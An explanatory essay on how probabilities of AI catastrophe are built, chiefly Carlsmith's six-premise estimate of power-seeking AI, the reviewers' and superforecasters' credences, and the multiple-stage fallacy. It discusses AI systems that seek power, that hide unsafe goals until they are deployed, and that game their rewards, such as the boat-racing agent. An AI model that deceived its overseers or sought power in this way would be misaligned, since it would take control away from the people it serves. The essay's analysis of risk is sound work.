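# Rough probabilities for AI catastrophe: how they are built, what they justify and how to state them

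## What does it mean to put a probability on an AI catastrophe?

A probability of AI catastrophe, informally called p(doom), is a person's numerical estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or another disaster that does comparably permanent harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, describes p(doom) as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation.

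In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that questions about p(doom) rose after Anthropic's warning. A few weeks later Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream". Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found the field of neural networks, who thought 10% "not unreasonable" but admitted in the same interview that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

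Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% thinks it probably won't happen, but people who give such numbers are often still alarmed. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), put the chance of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% and called that risk "disturbingly substantive". He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Hanania, a sceptic, worked out an 88% chance that the doomers are wrong in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*. He wrote that the other 12% "still seems pretty high", though he expected further arguments to bring it down. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the case for safety work even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand.

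An argument is low-confidence, as the term is used here, if the person making it gives its conclusion a probability below one half. Many warnings about AI are not low-confidence. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thinks it more than 50% likely that humanity does not have a decade left, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, so he believes his conclusion in the ordinary sense. A probability below one half also doesn't determine what the person who holds it will do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes figures of about 10–25% to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, and notes that all three were continuing to build the technology.

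### Which event, and by when

A probability means little unless its author names an event and a date. The event is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith takes his version of the definition from the philosopher Toby Ord.

An existential catastrophe is different from a very large disaster, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the two separate probabilities. If an AI-designed pandemic killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt, that would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. People might also permanently lose control over their future through slow institutional change, which would be existential even without any single disaster. So the probability of a very large AI disaster can be higher or lower than the probability of an existential catastrophe, and anyone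 who quotes one as the other is giving the probability of a different event.

Dates are just as easy to misstate. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later restates it as a forecast for 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

### Credences and bets

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes Bruno de Finetti's classic way of making this exact. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell it at £10, your credence in the event is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* uses odds of 1 to 1 to explain what it means to call a hidden coin 50% likely to be heads.

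Betting also gives a test of whether a person's credences are consistent with one another. Suppose someone has credence 0.10 that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2050 and credence 0.95 that it won't. She will pay £10 for a ticket that pays £100 if the catastrophe happens, and £95 for a ticket that pays £100 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £105 to get £100 and loses £5 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. A person is open to a Dutch book if and only if her credences break the rules of probability. Credences that obey the rules are called coherent.

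Coherence rules out some combinations of probabilities. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person who gives 5% to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 and 8% to AI-caused extinction by the same date has made a mistake, and we can show this without knowing anything about AI. But coherence is compatible with very different probabilities. One person can be coherent at 0.1% and another at 90%, and if either is unreasonable, it must be because of how they handled the evidence.

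Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if he wins, though a man in the UK placed such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, for a payout of a million pounds. The usual solution is to ask what price a person regards as fair for a ticket, whether or not she ever buys it or could enjoy the winnings. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who worked out much of this theory in the 1920s, also thought that every decision is in a sense a bet. Business Today reports that Soares has put no money into his retirement account for about a decade, which reveals something about how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

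### The objection that one-off events have no probability

Many people think the real difficulty is that there is no record of similar cases from which to calculate the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer who puts a driver's chance of an accident at 4% has records of thousands of similar drivers. On the frequency interpretation of probability, the proportion of those drivers who had an accident is the probability. But humanity will develop advanced AI only once, and will either survive or not.

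The mathematician Richard von Mises held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". If he was right, "10% by 2036" is meaningless rather than inaccurate.

Strict frequentism has consequences that are hard to accept, however. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias, but few people want to conclude that it had no chance in between. Presidential elections raise the same problem. Von Mises defined probability over infinite sequences, so strictly his "probability of death" has no meaning for a million people either. A frequentist who gives a single case a probability by putting it in a class with others must also choose the class. A man who is a non-smoker and a philosophy professor belongs to at least three classes, since he is also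 male, and the frequency of reaching 80 is different in each.

Subjectivists reply that probability measures belief, and that people have stronger and weaker beliefs about one-off events. Scott Alexander defends this position in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a team of experts who study whether humans can land on Mars by 2050 and conclude that it is "very unlikely". Nobody objects to that sentence, though it concerns an event with no frequency. But "very unlikely" also describes a landing on Pluto by 2050 or a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which are even less likely. Alexander argues that once the team has to distinguish these cases, "about 5%" is clearer than any series of adverbs.

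Alexander's second argument is based on track records. The forecasting group Samotsvety might give a 17% chance that a president will face impeachment. According to Alexander, the group's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so events it gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. An oil trader who used the group's numbers would do better over the years than one who used random numbers. If someone objects on metaphysical grounds that 17% is not really a probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and still treat it as a probability. He gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

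This seems to be enough to answer von Mises. Alexander's essay is less secure where it says that a person with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should be at 50%, and that people object only because they know quite a lot. The 50% comes from dividing the future into two outcomes, survival and destruction. If we instead divide it into survival, destruction by accident and destruction by malice, and spread belief evenly, the probability of destruction is two thirds. Ignorance alone therefore does not produce a number, and we need the knowledge that Alexander goes on to list, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

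The more serious critics of p(doom) accept, as Alexander does, that the number means something, so they do not rely on the frequency argument. They disagree with him about whether the number is any good. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that they largely agree with Alexander about unique events in principle. But they argue that an estimate of AI extinction has neither a suitable class of past cases nor a trustworthy theory behind it, so it amounts to "feelings dressed up as numbers", and a government should not base costly policy on it. Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars.

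### Chains of conditions

Most worked estimates of AI catastrophe break the story into steps, and the rule for combining steps is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The middle factor is a conditional probability, the probability of B assuming A is true. It is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two claims, and repeating this step extends the rule to three or more.

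A traveller who has to change trains in the evening wants to know her chance of being stranded overnight. Her first train runs late 20% of the time. When it is late, she misses her connection half the time. If both happen, there is a 30% chance that the last train of the night doesn't run. She multiplies 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 and gets 3%.

The conditions make a large difference. Over all her journeys, including the punctual ones, she misses the connection only 12% of the time, and the last train fails to run on only 5% of nights. Multiplying those everyday rates would give 0.2 × 0.12 × 0.05, or 0.12%, which is 25 times too low. The failures tend to happen together, because a late first train leaves less time for the connection and the storm that delayed it may also stop the last one. Carlsmith reached his 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before.

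### Why a good argument can leave its conclusion improbable

There is another route to a low credence, and it needs no chain. A person may hear one argument, find it good, and still think the conclusion probably false. This can look like stubbornness. Bayes' rule, which governs how a coherent person revises a credence in the light of evidence, shows that it need not be. In the form that uses odds, the rule is:

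odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a claim is surprising enough that you start with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. You then find evidence that is 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds are 50 to 999, which is a probability of 50 ÷ 1,049, or about 4.8%.

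Suppose that one of 1,000 equally surprising claims is true, and that an argument this good turns up for every true claim but for only 2% of false ones. Such arguments will then turn up for the true claim and about 20 of the 999 false ones. A listener who hears one and can't yet tell these 21 claims apart should raise her credence in the conclusion from 0.1% to almost 5%. That is almost 48 times higher, but she should still bet against the conclusion. To bring her to even odds, the evidence would have to be 999 times likelier if the claim were true than if it were false.

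Two people can therefore agree completely about how good an argument is and still reach very different probabilities. The same evidence moves someone who started at 1 in 100 to about 34%, and someone who started at 1 in 10,000 to about 0.5%.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior. Carlsmith admits to a background sense that detailed pictures of the future, including his own, generally turn out wrong. Alexander thinks the world's long survival warrants a low prior for AI doom, though not as low as the prior for doom from a new way of cracking walnuts. His earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, rejects the argument that one should stay at "very low" because things rarely kill humanity and the situation is too uncertain for strong arguments. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth, he points out, nobody would know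 what was going to happen, but nobody would find the historical record reassuring, because the sighting would immediately outweigh the base rate. Much of the disagreement is about whether today's AI is more like the starship or the walnut cracker.

### Low probability and low confidence

A credence of 4.8% can still matter, because expected value is usually what matters for a decision. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 4.8% chance of losing a £300,000 house is an expected loss of £14,400, so the owner has good reason to insure it even if she is fairly sure it won't burn down.

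Having a low credence is different from being unsure what your credence should be. Alexander illustrates the difference with coins. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads. So does a coin you suspect is biased when you don't know which way, and so does an unknown device whose outcomes a stranger has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". The probability is the same in all three cases, although you know far more about the fair coin. Low probabilities can also differ in how well they are supported. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can support the low probability of a civilisation-ending asteroid strike with a physical model and a record of thousands of smaller impacts. Carlsmith's 5% was also low, but he called it "highly-unstable". A low-confidence argument is therefore one that gives its conclusion a low probability, whether or not its author is settled on the figure.

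## How is an estimate built from a chain of premises?

Joseph Carlsmith's 5% estimate is a useful example because he published a probability for every step, and other people later gave their own for the same steps. He wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and released a public draft in April 2021. He considers only one kind of catastrophe, in which people build AI systems with faulty objectives, the systems seek power because it is useful for almost any objective, and humanity permanently loses control to them. He chose 2070 as the end date so that many of his readers could expect to live to see the outcome.

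The table lists his six premises, and its last column multiplies the conditional credences as it goes.

| | Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
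| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

"Highly capable" means better than the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith hardly argues for the first premise. His 65% is a personal forecast that draws on other research at Open Philanthropy, and he invites readers who disagree to use their own number. A reader who is now certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. He gives the second premise 80% because the ability to plan is useful for many jobs. Most of the other 20% covers the possibility that collections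 of specialised systems do those jobs instead.

The third premise, which I'll call alignment difficulty, is harder to grasp because it compares two engineering tasks. A system counts as aligned here if it doesn't seek power in the situations it actually encounters, even if it isn't perfectly safe. Carlsmith expects perfect safety to be very difficult, especially with methods like today's, where developers select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour and don't directly control their objectives. But he thinks the lower standard may be achievable. Developers could penalise visible power-seeking during training, ordinary testing should catch many faults, and companies have reason to fear lawsuits and public anger. A system could pretend to be safe until its release, but only if it cared about being released and nobody caught it. He gives the premise a probability of 40%.

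Carlsmith then gives 65% to a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates with about six Hurricane Katrinas. The conditions matter most for this premise. He says the probability "goes up a lot" once we assume premises 2 and 3, because companies are then probably already building dangerous systems that somebody will be tempted to use. He goes no higher than 65% mainly because he hopes smaller accidents will have served as a warning. Total disempowerment is a much bigger event than a trillion dollars of damage, so he gives it 40%, though he thinks a world that has got that far is in serious trouble. He admits he hasn't thought much about the 95%.

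### Why Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound

The product is the probability that all six premises are true. But a catastrophe of this kind could also happen when one of them is false:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises true) + P(catastrophe, and at least one premise false)

The second term can't be negative, so the total is at least as high as the product. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Someone might accidentally release a system that nobody would have chosen to release. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for cases like these. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power, or in which misaligned systems do damage without seeking power.

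However, the product is a lower bound only for someone who accepts the six credences. A reader who assigns 10% to alignment difficulty and agrees with Carlsmith about everything else gets a product of 1.3%.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no new credences for the premises, so a reader can't work out which of them had changed. The familiar breakdown multiplies to his earlier estimate of 5%, so it doesn't support the later figure, though some people quote it as if it did.

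### Which premises matter most

A premise with a credence of 50% halves the total, so we can measure each premise's contribution in halvings. Getting from 100% down to 5.1% takes about 4.3 halvings. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each have a credence of 40%, which equals 1.32 halvings, so together they account for 2.64, or about 62% of the reduction. Premises 1 and 4 contribute about 15% each, incentives 8%, and the final premise less than 2%. Comparing the logarithms of the credences gives the same shares.

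These shares depend on how Carlsmith divided his argument into premises. If he had merged premises 4 and 5, the combined premise would have had a credence of 26% and the largest share.

The total is also more sensitive to a change in a low credence than to an equal change in a high one. If Carlsmith raised his credence in the alignment difficulty premise from 40% to 50%, the total would rise by a factor of 1.25, to 6.4%. Adding the same ten points to the incentives premise, from 80% to 90%, would raise the total to only 5.8%.

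Ten percentage points is a small disagreement about any of these questions, and I doubt that many people could say why they were at 40% rather than 50% on alignment difficulty. But small differences in the same direction compound. Raising each of the first five credences by ten points brings the overall estimate to 12%, and lowering them by ten points brings it to 1.8%. Small shifts in several credences could therefore explain why Carlsmith's estimate doubled between 2021 and 2022.

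His own tests produced an even wider range, from about 1% with low-end values for the premises to about 40% with high-end values. The range narrowed when he drew each credence at random from a distribution, presumably because six separate draws are rarely all low or all high. But he warned that this method misses some correlations. A person who is too optimistic about one premise may well be too optimistic about the others for the same reason. The result is also only as stable as the judgements that go into it. Carlsmith reported that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind that day.

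### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the draft and give their own credences. Carlsmith (2021) published the results that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and later added two more reviews, making twelve. Seven are below, with Carlsmith for comparison. I multiplied each person's credences, and the last column shows the total that the person gave.

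| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. $1tn damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
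| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | >77% |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. It would be a mistake to average the totals or treat them as a poll. In the discussion below *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith explained that he and his colleagues had chosen some of the reviewers because they were known to be more pessimistic or more optimistic than he was. One reader there complained that the reviewers included hardly any mainstream machine-learning researchers.

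The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's numbers before they chose their own. Four of the twelve gave the premise about incentives exactly 80%, as he had. A reader who worked through the premises separately from the review admitted to having "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report". The reviewers' agreement with Carlsmith is probably weaker support for his numbers than if they hadn't seen them first.

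Thorstad, a philosopher, puts the probability at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He is more confident than Carlsmith that the relevant systems will be feasible by 2070 and that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. His total is lower mostly because his credence in alignment difficulty is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's and his credence in disempowerment is 80 times lower, a combined factor of 32,000. If he adopted Carlsmith's 40% for both premises and kept the rest of his own numbers, his total would be 0.7%, higher than Aschenbrenner's.

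One commenter "guffawed" at Thorstad's total. Another answered that extreme credences are not wrong in principle, since anyone who considers millions of possibilities has to give most of them tiny probabilities. That seems right to me, but Thorstad still needed a good reason for the 0.1% that produced much of the total. The 0.1% means that alignment is much harder than the dangerous alternative in only one of a thousand worlds where these systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them.

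Thorstad's main complaint in the review was that Carlsmith hadn't argued enough for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power helps with nearly any goal. He makes the same complaint at much greater length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In his view, Carlsmith has to show that AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it, not only that power would be useful to them.

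Thorstad grants that training goes wrong in small ways. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. But he notes that many such examples involve very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, by then an old language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

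Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, it shows that if you shuffle the values an agent puts on different outcomes, the agent will prefer keeping its options open to being shut down under most of the shuffled versions. Thorstad replies that we can't infer how likely an agent is to have one of these versions from how many there are. He gives the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He has many more ways to harm her, such as robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, than to help her, but this doesn't make it a matter of luck that he would help.

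I think this is a good answer to anyone who regards the theorem as proof that AI systems will be dangerous. The GPT-4o example is less convincing, because it is evidence that the model understands what people want, while Carlsmith is worried about what a system will be motivated to do. He had already distinguished the two in 2021, when he wrote that a system programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even after it has learned what humans mean by "good". Thorstad himself accepts that a system with plans to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce them.

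Thorstad's 2026 conclusion also falls well short of supporting the credence in his earlier review. He concludes that the leading arguments don't establish the kind of instrumental convergence Carlsmith needs. A person can agree with that and still give alignment difficulty 5% or 20%, since a claim may be true even if nobody has yet found a good argument for it. Going as low as 0.1% also requires a reason to think the claim very unlikely from the start.

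Aschenbrenner's total is about a tenth of Carlsmith's. He gives premises 2, 3 and 4 the same credences as Carlsmith, but he thinks that the systems are less likely to be feasible by 2070, that people are more likely to regain control, and that a world run by uncorrected AI might not be so bad, since its values would probably be only subtly wrong. He supports his view on regaining control by comparing AI to China, which he describes as a misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. He argues that competition and correction usually keep such agents in check, and he expects the same for AI. He mentions the obvious counterargument that the AI systems would be much smarter than everyone else.

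### Totals that don't match their premises

Most of the reviewers' totals are the products of their credences in the premises, but Kokotajlo, a forecaster, gave a total of 65% even though his credences multiply to about 44%. In a comment under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the product because he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged tendency of long chains to produce numbers that are too low. Carlsmith's summary of his review also mentions an argument from "minimal deference to pessimists", presumably that people even more pessimistic than Kokotajlo deserve at least some weight. His 65% is therefore a judgement about the whole question that takes the 44% into account along with other considerations.

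The credences of Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, multiply to 0.4%. He accepted that figure as his overall estimate but was surprised by it, because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent.

Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three premises, to see whether the number of premises affected his answer. He gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a resulting catastrophe, which makes 4.6%, close to his original total. He didn't think this was much of a test, since he had got used to thinking in terms of six premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He then guessed at all six (the numbers in the table) and got about 69%. Dividing the question differently changed his total by eight points. He thought both totals were too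 low.

### The superforecasters' review

A second set of reviewers were superforecasters, people with a record of predicting events over the next few years unusually well. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, to review its own employee's report. Twenty-one superforecasters first made their forecasts in isolation. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another as a team, and some other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round of changes.

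The median estimates for Carlsmith's six premises in that round were, in order, 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The median for the whole argument was 1%, compared with his original estimate of 5%.

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their medians up to and including the premise about a trillion dollars of damage gives 10.4%, close to his 13.5%. They disagreed almost entirely about what would happen after that. Carlsmith gave a 38% chance that such a disaster would go on to become an existential catastrophe (40% × 95%), while the superforecasters' medians imply 2% (5% × 40%). The superforecasters thought a very expensive AI disaster was quite possible but expected humanity to recover from it, which a reader couldn't tell from the totals alone.

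The superforecasters' 40% for the final premise is largely an ethical judgment about how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently to AI. Success at predicting elections doesn't obviously make a person better at such judgments.

Multiplying all six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% that Good Judgment reported. The two figures can differ without either being an error, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. Ann gives them 20% and 90%, Ben gives them 90% and 20%, and Cal gives them 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. But multiplying each forecaster's own figures gives 18% for Ann, 18% for Ben and 4% for Cal, so the median is 18%. Ann and Ben each give a low probability to only one premise, and taking the medians first combines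 the low figures for both.

The product of the medians can also be higher than the median total. If three people give two premises probabilities of 10% and 90%, 50% and 50%, and 90% and 10%, the medians multiply to 25%, but the median total is 9%. When a group's members disagree about different premises, the medians don't necessarily describe anybody's view, so it is safer to calculate each person's total before taking the median. Some superforecasters may also have chosen a total directly, as Kokotajlo did, in which case even their own probabilities for the premises wouldn't multiply to it.

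Good Judgment also asked some broader questions. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and a 6% chance, if it arrived by then, that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These answers are consistent with their 1%, because the 6% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070 and allows another 130 years for a catastrophe. But the 40% for AGI is hard to reconcile with the 80% for the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. The definitions differ, but perhaps not by enough to explain a factor of two.

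### What the breakdown adds to the total

The strongest reason to publish the premises is that two people can reach the same total from very different probabilities. David Wallace, a philosopher, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both reviewed Carlsmith's report and arrived at 2%. Wallace gave the relevant systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but he was worried about what would happen if they were. The engineer put their feasibility at 90% but was fairly sure that warnings and corrections would keep any damage below a trillion dollars.

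If it became clear tomorrow that such systems were feasible, and nothing else changed, Wallace's total would jump to about 17%, while the engineer's would rise to 2.5%. Someone who had seen only their 2% totals could not have known that the same news should alarm Wallace and barely affect the engineer.

Breaking the argument into premises also lets readers check the evidence for each one separately. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reviewed the evidence for the middle of the argument. She found strong evidence that AI systems satisfy the letter of their instructions while missing the point. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. Hadshar found less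 evidence that systems learn the wrong goals in training and then pursue them elsewhere. She knew of no public example at the time of a misaligned system seeking power, and the case for that premise rested mostly on conceptual arguments. A sceptic who says there is no evidence for AI catastrophe is therefore wrong about some steps, though in 2023 the objection was reasonable for others.

This method works only if people read each premise the same way. Carlsmith admits that he didn't word his premises precisely enough for a prediction market. His first premise uses the term "strategic awareness" for an understanding of how power works. The term could be read in two ways, so one of the superforecasters gave two sets of forecasts, which Carlsmith averaged.

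## Does multiplying premises make the estimate too low?

Kokotajlo's credences multiplied to 44%, but he gave a total of 65% to allow for an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that people who split an event into stages and multiply the probabilities tend to get too low a number. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example was a forecast about Donald Trump.

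In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to survive six stages, which the wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists as a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and an endgame. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his explanation that a 50% chance at each stage gives 2%. The arithmetic is right, since six 50% chances multiplied together give about 1.6%.

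By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put his chances at 75%, and he won the nomination.

Yudkowsky objects to the 50% Silver gave each of the last two stages, not to a low forecast in 2015, when Trump's success would have surprised most people. If Trump had already got through the first four stages, Silver must have been wrong about Republican voters, and the last two should have looked much easier. If Silver was right about the first four stages and the markets were right about the last two, the forecast should have been 1/16 × 75%, or 4.7%, about three times Silver's figure.

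*Nate Silver and predicting Trump* (2016) reproduces Silver's own explanation, which was that his early numbers were "educated guesses", that he got anchored on the first of them and that he was slow to change his mind. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, adds that Silver had no statistical model because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. According to *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver thought 2% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Six stages multiply to about 2% if each has a probability of 50%, and to about 12% if each has a probability of 70%, so raising each stage by 20 percentage points turns the forecast he regretted into one he would have defended.

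Silver also pointed out that it is hard to judge a probabilistic forecast from one event (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*). Things with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Trump's nomination illustrates well how the fallacy could work, but it is weak evidence that people commit it regularly.

### What can go wrong if the rule is right

Yudkowsky describes three errors people make when they multiply the probabilities of stages. They estimate a stage's probability without assuming that every earlier stage has happened, or they assume it but adjust the probability too little. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more. *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes his advice to give up the method altogether.

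The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying the premises does not itself make the estimate too low. If the product is too low as a probability that all the stages happen, at least one of the inputs was too low. If it is too low only as a probability of the outcome, the estimate leaves out another route to that outcome. The multiple-stage fallacy is therefore a claim about psychology, that people who estimate in stages make mistakes mostly in one direction, and it needs psychological evidence.

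### Stages with a common cause

The error about conditional probabilities can be large. Suppose an outcome requires three stages, and one hidden fact affects them all. In Trump's case, the hidden fact might be that Republican voters liked him much more than commentators realised. Suppose this fact has a 0.5 probability of being true, and each stage has a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false.

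Before anything has happened, every stage looks like a coin toss, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Someone who multiplies the three coin tosses gets 12.5%. To get the right answer, we work out the product separately for each state of the hidden fact and then average:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

The chain rule also gives 36.5% if each stage's probability is conditional on passing the earlier stages. The first stage has a probability of 0.5. Passing it raises the probability of the hidden fact from 50% to 90%, so the second stage has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Passing both raises the probability of the hidden fact to almost 99%, so the third has a probability of 0.89. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 gives 36.5%.

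The gap grows with the number of stages. Six 50% chances multiply to Silver's 1.6%, but if this hidden fact affected all six, the true figure would be 26.6%, about 17 times higher.

Silver surely knew about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky argues that people adjust their estimates far less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. A forecaster in August 2015 could suppose that Trump had won the first four stages and still picture a candidate who was likely to lose.

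The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers suggest that there may be a hidden fact of this kind in arguments about AI. If we rank Carlsmith and the seven reviewers in the earlier table by their credence that alignment is difficult, credence in disempowerment never falls as we move up the ranking. Thorstad is at the bottom on both questions and Soares is at or near the top. Eight people is a small sample, and Open Philanthropy picked some of them for their views. But one underlying belief, such as how far AI systems will outstrip the people who supervise them, could easily drive both answers. A person who is unsure about that belief should raise her credence in disempowerment when she assumes that alignment is difficult.

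Ignoring dependencies between stages can also make the estimate too high. If AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, governments would probably become more careful, which would make total disempowerment less likely than if the same systems had shown no sign of being dangerous. Carlsmith allowed for this when he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. We therefore have to know how the stages are connected before we can say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

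### Avoiding extreme probabilities

Multiplying six stages at 80% each gives 26%, while six at 90% gives 53%. Few people could justify choosing 80% over 90% for a question about AI in the 2040s, but the choice roughly doubles the total. If the correct total were 90%, each of six equal stages would need a probability above 98%, which would seem reckless to anyone who has read about overconfidence.

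*Multiple stage fallacy* makes this point with the prediction markets. In March 2016 they gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination, which implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the party convention. The 90% was sensible because a candidate who arrives with a majority of the delegates already has nearly everything he needs to win. But a forecaster giving that number without a market price to cite would have seemed overconfident.

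Reluctance to use extreme probabilities can also raise the total. Suppose the correct conditional probabilities of three stages are 10%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 4.5%. A forecaster who avoids extremes might write 20%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 8%. This estimate is too high because doubling the 10% raises the product more than cutting the 90% by a ninth lowers it.

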